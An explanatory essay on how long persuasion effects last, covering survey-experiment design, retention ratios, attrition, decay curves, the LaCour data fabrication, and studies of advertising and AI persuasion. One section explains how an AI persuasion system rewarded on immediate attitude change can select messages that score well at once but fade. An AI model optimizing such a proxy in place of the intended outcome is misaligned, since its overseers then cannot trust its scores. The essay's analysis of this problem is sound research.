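# How long persuasion lasts, and the problem of rewarding a system before anyone knows

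## Why the time of measurement matters

Researchers have measured the effects of persuasion in experiments for decades, usually by asking people for their opinion a few minutes after a message or conversation. Many of the changes they find shrink over the following days and weeks, and some disappear. Anyone who wants to know whether a message had consequences outside the survey needs to know how much of the change remains, and for how long. So do the people who oversee automated persuasion systems, because these systems usually learn from the early measurement.

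### Attitudes and experiments

An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable judgement of something, such as a policy, a party or a product. In surveys, people typically rate how much they agree with a statement, such as "The government should build more nuclear power stations", on a scale from 0 to 100. One point on this scale counts as one percentage point (pp).

The political scientist Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, uses a simple model of how people arrive at that number. A respondent has a set of considerations (the cost of a power station, say, or the emissions it would save), each with a weight, and the answer is the weighted sum:

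answer = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …

A message can change a respondent's answer by changing how much weight they give to a consideration, such as cost, or by raising one they had never thought of. Either change can reverse, because the weight can return to its earlier level and the respondent can forget the new consideration. An answer recorded right after the message may therefore reflect a view that lasts less than a week.

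Researchers measure a message's effect with a randomized experiment. They randomly assign people to receive the message (the treated group) or not (the control group), so the two groups are similar on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate one of ten UK policy stances from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each participant to a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, or to a chat with ChatGPT on a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the same stance again. The neutral chat is an "active" control because people in that group also spend time writing to a partner, so a difference between the groups does not simply come from having had a conversation.

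The effect of a message is the difference between the average answers of the group that received it and the control group. One person's change is a poor substitute, because a participant who moves from 40 to 55 might have moved to 50 anyway, after reading the morning's news or interpreting the question differently the second time. Nobody can observe what that person would have answered without the message, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Comparing the averages of randomly formed groups avoids this problem, but it gives the effect only for the group as a whole. The control group matters more as the delay grows, because far more can affect a person's opinions in ten months than in ten minutes.

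### Decay and the retention ratio

An invented example shows how this works over time. The figures are average agreement on a 0–100 scale.

| | Before | Minutes after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated group | 50 | 62 | 58 |
| Control group | 50 | 52 | 55 |
| Difference | 0 | 10 | 3 |

The immediate effect is 10 pp. The lasting effect, which always needs a stated delay, is 3 pp after one month. Decay is the loss between the two, and the retention ratio expresses what is left:

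retention ratio = lasting effect ÷ immediate effect = 3 ÷ 10 = 30%

The treated group was up 12 points at first and 8 points a month later. The control group had meanwhile risen by 5 points without any persuasion, so someone who looked only at the treated group would wrongly conclude that two thirds of the change had lasted.

Some participants never answer the follow-up, which is the second survey of the same people. Researchers call this loss attrition. Those who answer may differ from those who do not, so when Coppock calculates the retention ratio, which he calls "average persistence", he measures the immediate effect only among people who also answered the follow-up.

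A retention ratio describes a group, and different patterns of individual change can produce the same ratio. In the invented example, every participant may have kept 30% of an initial change, or 30% of participants may have kept all of it while the rest kept none. Coppock constructs a more extreme case, in which half of a sample changes at once but reverts by the follow-up, and by then the other half has changed. The group's retention ratio is 100%, although nobody's initial change lasted.

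Measured retention ratios vary widely. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect of the AI conversations fell from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp when the same people answered again five to ten months later. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 participants on people's readiness to accept that they may be wrong. Its retention ratio after 14 days was 1.02, or practically no loss, but the estimate is imprecise, and the confidence interval for the loss runs up to about half of the original effect. The two experiments also measured different outcomes after very different delays, so they do not show that one kind of conversation has longer-lasting effects than the other.

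A single follow-up cannot show how the effect decays either. If the invented effect shrinks in a straight line, it is gone within two weeks of the follow-up. If it loses the same share every month (exponential decay), 0.9 pp is left after two months. It may also level off at 3 pp. Only exponential decay has a single half-life, a fixed time in which the effect halves, which would be about 17 days in this example.

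### The complaint about survey experiments

In the standard survey experiment, as Coppock describes it, researchers collect background information, deliver the message and record the outcome within a few minutes. Gaines, Kuklinski and Quirk (2007), whom Coppock quotes, objected that the value of such results for politics depends on how long the effects last, and that the relevant periods are "measured in weeks, or months, not minutes". An immediate effect of 10 percentage points could fade within hours or endure. If even very persuasive messages fade that quickly, a campaign that advertises early wastes its money, but if they endure, two years of campaigning may add up to a substantial effect on the election result.

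According to *How Quickly We Forget* (2013), a study of election advertising, scholars do not usually test how long the effects of mass communication last, and typically find rapid decay when they do.

Some fading is to be expected, because people may forget what a message told them or meet the opposing argument in the days that follow. Coppock also lists the possibility that participants give the answer they think the researchers want, and feel no such pressure later. In that case, part of the immediate effect was never a change of attitude, so its disappearance is not a loss of persuasion. A follow-up therefore also tests whether the first measurement was sound. Hackenburg and colleagues use theirs this way, arguing that effects still visible after months are hard to explain by politeness or inattention.

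Measuring persuasion immediately is a bigger problem in some cases than in others. A request for a donation at the end of a conversation, or a message on the morning of an election, only has to work for minutes or hours. For a policy preference, trust in an institution, or a vaccination decision months away, what matters is whether the effect lasts, and an immediate measurement can't show that.

### Rewards, reward models and credit

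The time of measurement matters for a second reason when a system learns from the result. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program takes actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. The program's developers choose a reward they can measure and hope that it corresponds to what they ultimately care about, but the two need not be related.

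An optimizer, broadly defined, is any process that keeps what scores well. Examples include reinforcement learning, software that tries out twenty versions of an advertisement and continues with the best, and a campaign team that does the same by hand. An optimizer can work without understanding why a version scored well or intending to produce a particular kind of attitude change.

Asking people to judge every output of a learning system would be slow and expensive, so developers often train a reward model, a second system that predicts the score people would give. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how chatbot developers commonly do this: they first train a language model that can follow users' questions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement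 Learning* (2026) adds that the human judge compares two answers to the same prompt, and that a penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. Because the reward model learns from human judgements, it can account for later effects only as far as those judgements do.

The same technique works with attitude change instead of preferences. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a participant's belief would change, and used its predictions to choose among possible replies. When they contacted participants from their first study again a month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained. The reward model was trained to predict the change during the conversation, so it could not distinguish a reply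 whose effect would last a month from one whose effect would not.

Waiting for the later result and using it as the reward raises another problem, which researchers call credit assignment. The system has to work out which earlier actions deserve credit for the outcome. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) gives the example of a chess program that receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and nothing until the game is over. If it wins, the last move is not the only cause, but the +1 does not identify which earlier moves were good and which were mistakes that the opponent failed to punish. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) points out that most practical decision problems share this feature. Feedback is late, noisy and carries little information about causes, so a learning system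 can hardly tell a lucky outcome from the result of a good decision.

Persuasion is in some respects a harder case than chess. Between a conversation in January and a follow-up in November, a participant reads the news, talks to friends and perhaps hears the same argument from someone else. With a control group, researchers can separate the conversation's average effect from these other influences. They still cannot identify which reply made the difference, or treat one participant's November rating as a reliable score for one January conversation.

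### The delayed-reward problem

A system that learns to persuade needs many scores quickly, and ratings at the end of each conversation supply them. The outcome that matters is whether people still hold the view months later, but that outcome does not exist yet when the system is learning. Because of this delayed-reward problem, training relies on the ratings. A developer who instead waited ten months for each result before making the next improvement would complete only six rounds in five years.

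In practice the early rating serves as a surrogate, an early measurement in place of a late outcome. How much harm this does depends on a point that is easy to overlook. For any message,

lasting effect = immediate effect × retention ratio

If all messages had the same retention ratio, the early score would exaggerate every effect but still rank the messages correctly. An optimizer would select the same message whether it used the early score or a later one, and its overseers would only need to lower their expectations.

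When messages differ in retention, the one with the larger immediate effect can have the smaller effect later. Suppose message A moves people by 10 pp at once and retains 30% of that effect after a month, while message B moves them by 6 pp and retains 60%. After a month, A's effect is 3 pp and B's is 3.6 pp. This rank reversal happens whenever B's advantage in retention (here a factor of 2) exceeds A's advantage in immediate effect (here a factor of about 1.7). An optimizer that receives only the immediate score keeps A and discards B, and it cannot detect the mistake from its data.

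The time of measurement raises two questions that need different evidence. The first is how much of an effect fades over a given period, and whether the ranking of messages changes. Experiments with follow-ups can answer it. The second is what a system learns to do when it is rewarded before the lasting effect is known. The experiments do not settle this second question, because even if early and late effects agree well across ordinary messages, an optimizer searches for unusual ones. It may find messages that score well immediately for reasons that have little to do with lasting change. Rewarding immediate change also does not prove that a system has learned to produce short-lived effects. Some messages have both immediate and lasting effects, and researchers would have to measure whether the system has found those.

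This suggests that an evaluator should first measure the effect with a control group and at least one follow-up, because without a lasting effect there is nothing to judge. The evaluator can then compare the result with evidence on similar messages and delays, since a retention ratio of 30% may be high for one kind of persuasion and low for another. If a decision can't wait for the follow-up, the evaluator has to predict the lasting effect from early signs and check how reliable those signs are. The last step is to judge the reward itself, by asking whether a system that improves its immediate score is also getting better at what the score was supposed to represent.

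## Measuring how long a change lasts

To measure how long a change lasts, researchers run a panel survey experiment, in which they survey the same people at least twice. They record a baseline, randomly assign participants to a treatment or control group, measure the immediate effect, survey both groups again later, and recalculate the immediate effect among the people who returned. A poor choice at any of these steps can make an effect look more or less durable than it is.

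### Baseline and random assignment

A baseline is a participant's answer before the message. Researchers can do without one because random assignment already makes the groups similar on average. Most of the 18 experiments that Coppock analysed asked only demographic questions before the message. A baseline mainly improves precision. People differ from one another far more than a message changes them, and adjusting for a baseline removes much of that variation. If baseline and later answers have a correlation of r, the adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance to 36%, so 1,000 participants with a baseline give about the same precision as 2,800 without one. The benefit shrinks over longer delays as people's answers drift from their baseline.

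The drawback of asking for a baseline is that some participants may feel bound to the position they stated before hearing the argument. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking some days earlier or by mixing the question with others.

Researchers must next choose a control group. An active control gives people a similar task without the persuasive content, which isolates the effect of that content and makes the two groups more likely to drop out at similar rates. An empty control, in which people only answer the questions, suits a campaign that wants to know the effect of contacting people it would otherwise have left alone. Coppock's experiment with newspaper opinion articles had both. Five groups each read an article on a different policy, a sixth group read none, and everyone answered questions on all five policies. Readers of the article on the Amtrak railway therefore served as an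 active control for the article on a flat tax. On policies they had not read about, the five groups gave answers indistinguishable from the sixth group's, so reading an article did not in itself change people's opinions.

Some experiments compare two opposing messages without a neutral group. Coppock cites one by Tewksbury and colleagues (2000), in which a news story favouring the regulation of hog farms produced 24.1 pp more support than a story opposing it. Three weeks later the difference was 25.2 pp. This is strong evidence that something lasted, but without a neutral group nobody can tell how much each story contributed, or whether one effect faded while the other grew.

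Researchers should recruit enough participants to measure the effect at follow-up. Measuring an effect of 3 percentage points with the same relative precision as one of 10 takes about eleven times as many people, even if nobody drops out. In a study by Druckman and Nelson (2003), also cited by Coppock, describing a bill in terms of special interests raised support for it by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. Ten days later the difference was 0.41 points, but only about half of the sample had returned. The second figure did not differ significantly from zero or from 0.71, so the study could not rule out either complete decay or no decay.

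### The immediate measurement

The immediate effect is the denominator of the retention ratio, so researchers need to ask for opinions soon after the message. But asking may itself help to preserve the effect. Someone who has just rated their opinion at 62 may give the same number a month later because they remember it or want to appear consistent. The retention ratio would then be too high for people who see a political advertisement at home, since they rarely have to rate their opinion straight afterwards.

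In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt showed American adults five policy questions, such as whether Congress should audit the Federal Reserve, and randomly decided for each question whether to add the positions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. They also randomly assigned participants to give their opinions either immediately and again three days later, or only after three days. Seeing the positions initially moved opinions about half a point towards the participant's preferred party on a seven-point scale, and about 50% of that effect remained three days later.

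Tappin and Hewitt had expected a larger lasting effect among participants who had answered immediately. They found no evidence of this, and in the raw averages the lasting effect was slightly smaller for that group. Memory of earlier answers is therefore an unlikely explanation for their result. But three days is a short delay, and a short statement of party positions is a much lighter treatment than a long conversation, so the test is worth repeating in other settings. Its drawback is that participants who do not answer immediately contribute nothing to the estimate of the immediate effect. Coppock used a simpler check in some of his experiments. He randomly varied whether the follow-up listed the answer options down the page or across it, which makes it harder to repeat a remembered answer. The change made a negligible difference.

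Participants' wish to please the researchers lowers the retention ratio if they feel it only in the first session. If the follow-up reminds them of the experiment, they may feel it again, and part of the apparent lasting effect would then be politeness. To guard against this, Coppock gave half of the participants in the newspaper experiment an extra article, and again the results barely changed.

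A real difference at the follow-up can come from something other than a persuasive argument. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott (2025), in *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*, asked Israeli participants whether the likelihood of a recession was higher or lower than a randomly chosen number, either 10% or 80%. Participants then gave their own estimates, and the two groups' averages differed by 16.1 percentage points, although the number contained no information. When participants answered again an average of 8.8 days later, without the number, a difference of 4.7 percentage points remained. An evaluator who finds a small effect after a week should therefore check whether it extends to related questions and decisions or is only a changed answer to one question.

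### The follow-up

In the follow-up, the treated and control groups answer the same questions without seeing the message again. Some topics can't be studied this way. Coppock left out experiments with invented election candidates because people can't say ten days later whether they prefer candidate A or B unless the researchers describe the candidates again, which would repeat the treatment.

The best delay before a follow-up survey depends on the decision it will inform. A campaign that advertises three weeks before an election needs a follow-up after three weeks. Measuring how an effect decays takes several follow-ups, with more of them early if most of the decay happens then. But some participants drop out with each additional survey, and the rest get another chance to rehearse their answers. Researchers can avoid the rehearsal by randomly assigning each participant to one delay, for example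 ten days, one month or three months. This requires more participants, but the groups remain comparable.

Comparing early and late answers is less reliable when delays aren't assigned at random. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues studied participants who replied between 5 and 14 days after the first survey. The effect was similar among those who replied within nine days and those who took longer, but prompt and slow repliers may be different kinds of people. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone in September 2026, a median of ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third. The third experiment also had different human persuaders, so comparing it with the other two would not isolate the effect of waiting longer.

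Researchers must also decide whether to tell participants that the surveys are connected. Announcing the follow-up makes a high return rate easier to achieve. Tappin and Hewitt announced a two-part survey and paid a 10% bonus to those who completed both parts, and 91% of the people who finished the first part finished the second. If the follow-up looks like an unrelated survey, participants have less reason to recall their earlier answers or try to please the researchers, but the researchers have to conceal the connection and get an ethics committee's approval to do so. A compromise is to announce further surveys in general terms and place the important questions among many others.

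### Participants who do not return

Researchers recalculate the immediate effect among the people who return, because using the effect among all participants can distort the retention ratio. Suppose a message has an immediate effect of 10 pp among all participants but 12 pp among those who later return, and a lasting effect of 3 pp. The retention ratio is 3 ÷ 12 = 25%, and dividing by 10 would wrongly give 30%. In the recession experiment, 4.7 ÷ 16.1 is about 29%, but the 16.1 comes from the 1,257 participants in the first survey and the 4.7 from the 895 who completed the second, so the ratio is only a rough guide to retention.

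Recalculating the immediate effect makes the two measurements refer to the same people, but it does not make the treated and control groups comparable if the message influenced who came back. Coppock therefore has to assume that the message does not affect whether any participant returns, and his ratios apply only to those who would return. If the message annoys its opponents so much that they leave the study, the treated group at the follow-up contains too many supporters, which can look like a lasting effect.

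Unequal return rates are the most visible warning that dropout may have biased a comparison. On one of Tappin and Hewitt's five questions, about foreign aid, 63 people in the control group and 29 in the treated group dropped out after treatment. Tappin and Hewitt thought the difference could be due to chance. Their results stayed essentially the same when they repeated the analysis without that question, and when they adjusted for participants' characteristics. Equal return rates do not rule out bias, because different kinds of people may have left each group in equal numbers. Researchers should therefore also compare the baseline answers of those who remain in each group.

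Reweighting corrects for differences that the researchers measured. They estimate each participant's probability of returning from characteristics such as age and baseline attitude, and weight each returning participant by 1 ÷ that probability. If only half of the younger participants return, each one who returns counts twice. The correction fails if people left for reasons the researchers did not record.

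Researchers can bound the effect without knowing why people left. Suppose 80% of the treated group and 70% of the control group return. If the message can only make people more likely to return, one eighth of the treated people who returned would have stayed away without it. The researchers can't tell which ones, so they calculate the effect twice, first leaving out the eighth with the highest answers and then the eighth with the lowest. Apart from sampling error, the true effect for people who would have returned with or without the message lies between the two results, which statisticians call Lee bounds.

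The bounds can be wide. If answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, removing the top eighth lowers the treated group's average by about 6 points. That is more than enough to cancel a lasting effect of 3 pp, even though a ten-point difference between return rates may not look large. Researchers can narrow the bounds by applying them to the change since baseline, which usually varies less than the answers themselves.

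A simpler check is to replace each missing answer with the participant's baseline answer, which assumes that everyone who left was unchanged. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in their 2025 study for the 2% to 4% of participants who left before giving their opinion after the conversation, and their key results held. The assumption matters little when 3% of answers are missing, but if 30% are missing at a follow-up, it reduces the estimated lasting effect by roughly 30%.

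In the 2026 study, 2,782 of 4,055 participants (69%) in the attitude experiments returned for the follow-up. Hackenburg and colleagues report that return rates did not differ between people who had talked to AI and those who had talked to human persuaders, and that the AI's advantage remained after reweighting and bounding. These checks support the comparison between AI and humans. But the share of the AI's effect that lasted is calculated by comparing the AI group with people who had the neutral chat, so an evaluator would want the same checks for that group. The researchers had also not preregistered a plan for the follow-up.

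### Uncertainty in the retention ratio

Both parts of a retention ratio are estimates with sampling errors. Let I be the immediate effect, L the lasting effect and R = L ÷ I. If the estimates are off by small amounts ΔI and ΔL, the ratio is off by approximately (ΔL − R × ΔI) ÷ I. Taking the variance of this expression gives the delta-method formula:

SE(R)² ≈ [SE(L)² + R² × SE(I)² − 2R × Cov(I, L)] ÷ I²

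SE is the standard error, the typical size of a sampling error, and Cov(I, L) is the covariance of the two estimates. The covariance is usually positive because the same people answer both surveys, and a positive covariance makes the ratio more precise.

Suppose the immediate effect is 10 percentage points (pp) and the lasting effect is 3 pp, each with a standard error of 1.5 pp, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The ratio of the lasting effect to the immediate one is 30%, with a standard error of about 13 pp and a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 56%. Both effects may be estimated reasonably well, but the ratio is consistent with anything from almost complete decay to the survival of more than half the effect. If the immediate effect is 3 pp and the lasting effect 0.9 pp, with the same standard errors and correlation, the ratio is still 30%, but its interval runs from −57% to 117%,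 which is too wide to be useful.

The formula becomes unreliable when the immediate effect is close to zero, because a small error in the denominator can change the ratio enormously or reverse its sign. Coppock instead used the bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws new samples from the participants, calculates the ratio in each and records how much it varies. He estimated that the retention ratio after ten days was 52% for the newspaper articles, with a standard error of 3 points, and 99% for an experiment on national identity, with a standard error of 114 points. An older alternative, Fieller's method, keeps every value r for which L − r × I does not differ significantly from zero. If the immediate effect is not clearly different from zero, the interval can be unlimited, which is the right answer.

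Researchers introduce another error when they report retention only for messages with a significant immediate effect. Suppose many messages have a true immediate effect of 4 pp and a true lasting effect of 2 pp, and each immediate estimate has a standard error of 2 pp. Only estimates above about 3.9 pp are significant, and these average about 5.5 pp because many of them are too high by chance. If the follow-up errors are independent of the immediate errors, the lasting estimates still average 2 pp, so retention appears to be about 36% when it is really 50%. Correlated errors change this bias and can cancel it, so its size is hard to judge from a published ratio.

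Measuring the selected messages again in a new sample solves the problem. Coppock did this with seven experiments, chosen partly because their original immediate effects were large and precise. Any chance errors that inflated the original estimates do not carry over to the new ones, although his results still describe messages that work well immediately and may not apply to others. Researchers should also avoid saying that an effect "persisted" or "did not persist" according to whether the follow-up was significant, as some earlier studies did. The lasting effect in percentage points, with its interval, is more useful and has no unstable denominator.

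### Three ways an effect can decay

Let R(t) be the retention ratio after t days. Three simple curves describe very different futures.

- Exponential decay: R(t) = 2^(−t/h). The effect halves every h days, and eventually almost nothing is left.
- Exponential decay to a floor: R(t) = f + (1 − f) × 2^(−t/h). A share f of the effect stays for good, and the half-life h applies only to the rest.
- Power law: R(t) = (1 + t/s)^(−b). The effect loses a smaller and smaller share each day but never quite stops shrinking. The number s sets how soon the decay slows down, and b sets how steep it is.

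A single half-life, such as the four days researchers have estimated for campaign advertising, fully describes the decay only if the first curve is right.

The two studies of AI conversations show how much the choice matters. Retention was about 39% after a month in the first study (the midpoint of the reported range) and 14% after a median of ten months in the later one. If decay is exponential, 39% after 30 days implies a half-life of 30 × ln 2 ÷ −ln 0.39, or about 22 days. After ten months, 0.39^10 of the effect should remain, or less than 0.01%. An immediate effect of 12.9 pp would have shrunk to about 0.001 pp, too small for any survey to detect, but the later study measured 1.9 pp.

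A floor of 14% fits both figures if the rest of the effect has a half-life of about 17 days. A power law with s = 4.7 days and b = 0.47 also fits both. The table gives the retention each curve predicts, counting a month as 30 days.

| Time since the conversation | Exponential | Exponential to a floor | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 73% | 71% | 58% |
| 1 month | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 3 months | 6% | 16% | 24% |
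| 10 months | under 0.01% | 14% | 14% |
| 2 years | practically 0% | 14% | 9% |

Each of the last two curves has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through both measurements, and the fit is not evidence for either curve. The two measurements also don't rule out exponential decay, because they come from studies with different AI models and participants. The effect may have had a half-life of 22 days in the first study and about 106 days in the second. The 14% is also uncertain. Even if the immediate effect were exact, the 95% interval for the lasting effect, 0.4 to 3.3 pp, would correspond to retention between about 3% and 26%.

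A follow-up after three months would help, but it would have to be large. With an immediate effect of 12.9 pp, the floor and the power law differ by only about 1 pp at three months. The confidence interval of the ten-month follow-up implies a standard error of about 0.7 pp, so a three-month survey with the same precision could easily fit the wrong curve better.

Better evidence comes from repeated follow-ups within one experiment. In Coppock's newspaper experiment, 52.1% of the effect remained after 10 days and 50.0% after 30 days, each with a standard error of 2.4 points. If the effect had kept decaying exponentially at the rate of the first 10 days, only 14% would have remained after 30 days. Coppock conjectures that people at first give a new consideration too much weight, then settle on a lower weight while keeping it in mind. Thirty days is too short to tell whether the remaining effect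 is permanent or declining very slowly.

A curve can also flatten because parts of the effect fade at different rates. If 56% of an effect disappears within days and the other 44% has a half-life of six months, about 39% remains after one month and 14% after ten. This could happen if some people forget the conversation quickly and others do not, or if effects on some issues fade faster than on others. In that case the effect has no floor and will eventually disappear. An evaluator who needs to predict retention beyond the last follow-up should therefore fit several curves and report the range of their predictions.

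### A fabricated panel

All these methods assume that real people answered the surveys. In 2014 Michael LaCour, a graduate student, and the political scientist Donald Green reported in *Science* that a conversation of about 20 minutes with a gay canvasser made voters much more favourable towards gay people, and that the change lasted for more than a year. As described, the design was excellent, because the voters had joined an apparently unrelated survey, nearly 90% of them answered again, and there were several follow-ups.

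David Broockman and Joshua Kalla admired the study and planned to extend it. Their own pilot survey in May 2015 had a much lower response rate, so they contacted the firm they believed had carried out the original survey, hoping to learn its method. The firm did not know of the project, had never employed the person they asked for, and said it lacked the capability for much of the recruitment described. Broockman and Kalla returned to the data and, with Peter Aronow, set out eight irregularities in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow 2015). They worked mostly with the control group, whose answers no canvasser had influenced.

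Voters had rated their feelings towards gay people from 0 to 100, and people's answers to this type of question usually vary a good deal from one survey to the next. In the second of the paper's two experiments, the control group's first ratings correlated at 0.96 to 0.97 with all three follow-ups, which is far too consistent. The changes between surveys followed a bell curve, and none of the 3,160 answers departed from it markedly. In real panels some answers do, because a few people misread the question, click carelessly or change their minds completely.

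The follow-up ratings also included few answers of exactly 50, which people with no strong feeling tend to choose. In the first survey, 231 of 1,203 control participants answered 50, but only 34, 23 and 20 did so in the three follow-ups. Among participants who had first answered 50, answers in the different follow-ups had practically no correlation with one another. If a change in the question's format had caused the drop, each person's follow-up answers should have been similar.

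Broockman and colleagues suspected that the first ratings came from a 2012 national survey that LaCour had access to. The two distributions were statistically indistinguishable, although LaCour and Green had described their participants as voters from Los Angeles County. Broockman and colleagues reproduced the distribution of a follow-up survey by adding random numbers from a bell curve to the national data and cutting off the results at 0 and 100. This procedure also explains why so many participants who had first given low ratings later answered exactly 0. Broockman and colleagues stressed that no single irregularity was conclusive, but that together the irregularities made it doubtful that anyone had collected the data as described.

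Green read their report on 17 May 2015 and two days later asked *Science* to retract the paper. LaCour had claimed $793,000 in research grants. He later admitted that they did not exist, according to Bartlett's *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour* (2015).

Broockman and Kalla noticed the unusually consistent ratings and high response rates months before their own survey failed to match them, but they set their doubts aside until then. Anyone who relies on a panel can make the same checks earlier. They need only the control group's raw answers to examine consistency, rounding and the correlations between follow-ups, and they can ask the survey firm to confirm that it did the work.

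## How long the effects of advertisements, news, canvassing and corrections last

In 2016, the year after they reported the irregularities in LaCour's data, Broockman and Kalla published a real experiment on doorstep conversations. The change they measured lasted at least three months, and few persuasion studies have found effects that last so long. Television advertisements for a candidate can lose their whole effect within a week, and the messages that researchers test in surveys lose, on average, about half of theirs within ten days. These results all come from ordinary human persuasion, and an evaluator can use them as a baseline for judging an automated system.

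### Television advertising

A campaign buys advertising where and when it expects to gain votes, so a rise in its support afterwards may have other causes. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) avoided this problem in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* by working with Rick Perry's campaign for re-election as governor of Texas in January 2006, before a March primary. In 18 of the state's media markets (areas served by the same television stations), the researchers randomly chose the week his advertisements started and how much airtime they received. Every day, interviewers telephoned randomly selected voters in each market and asked which candidate they preferred, without mentioning the advertisements.

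The main advertisement combined pictures of Texan landscapes, schools and doctors' offices with Perry's words about his pride in the state. According to the central result, quoted in Washington Monthly, every 1,000 gross rating points of advertising, or about ten viewings per household, raised Perry's vote share by 4.73 percentage points in the week the advertisements ran. A week later the effect was −0.17 percentage points. The campaign paid less than $5 per persuaded voter but may have kept little of that gain a week or two later, according to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomized experiments.

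Gerber and colleagues measured the effect week by week, so their result does not show whether it disappeared in two days or in six. *How Quickly We Forget*, by Seth Hill and three colleagues, gives an estimate in days. They used a survey that interviewed about 12,000 people, different ones each day, in the two months before the 2000 presidential election. They knew how many advertisements for George W. Bush and Al Gore had run in each person's media market on each of the previous 42 days, so they could estimate how much each day's advertising still influenced that person's answers. Per viewing, advertisements from the day of the interview had 38 times the effect of those from the preceding six weeks.

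Nobody had assigned these advertisements at random, so the estimate depends on statistical adjustment for differences between places and weeks. As a check, Hill and his colleagues looked separately at the 7% of respondents who watched no television news and presumably watched little television. They found no effect of advertising on this group.

Their main estimate, a half-life of about four days, is less certain than it sounds because the result varies with the decay curve fitted to the data. The half-life was 11 days with exponential decay and two days with a power law. With a Weibull curve, 80% of the effect was gone after three days. The power law and the Weibull fitted slightly better than the other curves, and both give a half-life of less than four days. About 5% to 10% of the effect remained after six weeks, depending on the curve.

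In the 2006 elections for governor, Senate and House of Representatives, the half-life was only one to two days. Hill and his colleagues saw no sign of a lasting effect, but they could not rule one out because few of these candidates had advertised early enough to provide much evidence. This half-life fits the Texas experiment, which also concerned a race for governor. After seven days, between 1% and 9% of the effect would remain, or at most 0.4 of the original 4.73 points.

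The ranking of the two sets of elections by advertising effect also reversed over time. Hill and his colleagues calculated what a candidate gains from two viewings per household a day when the opponent has only one. In the 2006 races, one day of this advantage was worth about 2.5 points on the same day, compared with 0.5 points in the presidential race. Advertisements from ten or more days earlier, however, had a larger remaining effect in the presidential race. Both differences were statistically significant. Measuring only the same-day effect would therefore have given the wrong ranking for a decision two weeks away. This reversal was between elections, not between two messages in the same campaign.

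A short-lived effect can still change a vote if the advertisement runs shortly before the election. When Hill and his colleagues used county election results from 2000 instead of survey answers, advertisements from the day before the election had about 28 times the effect, per viewing, of those from the previous 42 days.

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaigns' use of canvassers, telephone calls and letters. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Contact long before the election did persuade people when researchers measured the effect immediately, but that effect decayed before election day. Contact shortly before the election usually had no initial effect. An evaluator who finds no effect at a follow-up therefore needs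 an earlier measurement to tell whether the effect decayed or never existed.

### News stories, arguments and party positions

Survey experiments can follow the same people over time, which the advertising studies mostly did not do. Coppock's 18 experiments are especially useful for comparing messages because his methods varied little between them. He measured each outcome within minutes and again after about ten days, and always calculated the share of the effect that remained in the same way. For 15 of the 18, he recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. On average, 44% of the immediate effect remained, with a standard error of 2 percentage points.

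Individual messages differed widely in how much of their effect lasted. Graphs of research on whether capital punishment deters crime retained 93% of their effect (standard error 8 points). Short videos about the minimum wage retained 62% (standard error 6), while statements of what economists think of a policy retained only 15% (standard error 4). In another experiment, Coppock presented gun control as a matter of either public safety or individual rights. The choice of words had a clear effect at first and none after ten days, although this estimate is much less precise (standard error 32).

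The 44% is a weighted average that gives more weight to more precise experiments. Based on the published standard errors, the newspaper articles and the economists' views together carry about 64% of the weight. The simple average of the 18 results is 46%, so the weighting barely changes the average. But only three of the 18 ratios lie between 40% and 60%, so "about half" is a poor guess for any particular message.

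The results of earlier news experiments, which Coppock reviews, vary just as much. In de Vreese (2004), reading news that presented the enlargement of the European Union as a matter of political strategy made participants more cynical about politics by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, but a week later the difference was 0.02. In Lecheler and de Vreese (2011), stressing the economic benefits of admitting Bulgaria and Romania to the EU raised support by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. The effect was 0.93 points after a day, 1.35 after a week and 0.81 after two weeks. The rise at one week is probably due to chance, which shows that a single follow-up can be misleading.

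News of real events may affect people for longer than advertisements do. Two studies cited in *How Quickly We Forget* found that reports of American deaths in the Iraq War lowered support for the war, and that support later recovered. One study estimated that the effect lasted about 30 days, and the other's results imply a half-life of about 30 days. However, these studies were not experiments, and newspapers report on a war repeatedly.

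The effects of printed arguments have lasted longer. In Coppock's newspaper experiment, half of the opinion articles' effect remained after 30 days, and *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) reported about the same. The two reports are so similar that they probably share data, so an evaluator should not count them as independent confirmation. Tappin and Hewitt also cite Kuziemko and colleagues (2015), who gave Americans detailed, interactive information about income inequality and found that some of its effects were about as large a month later.

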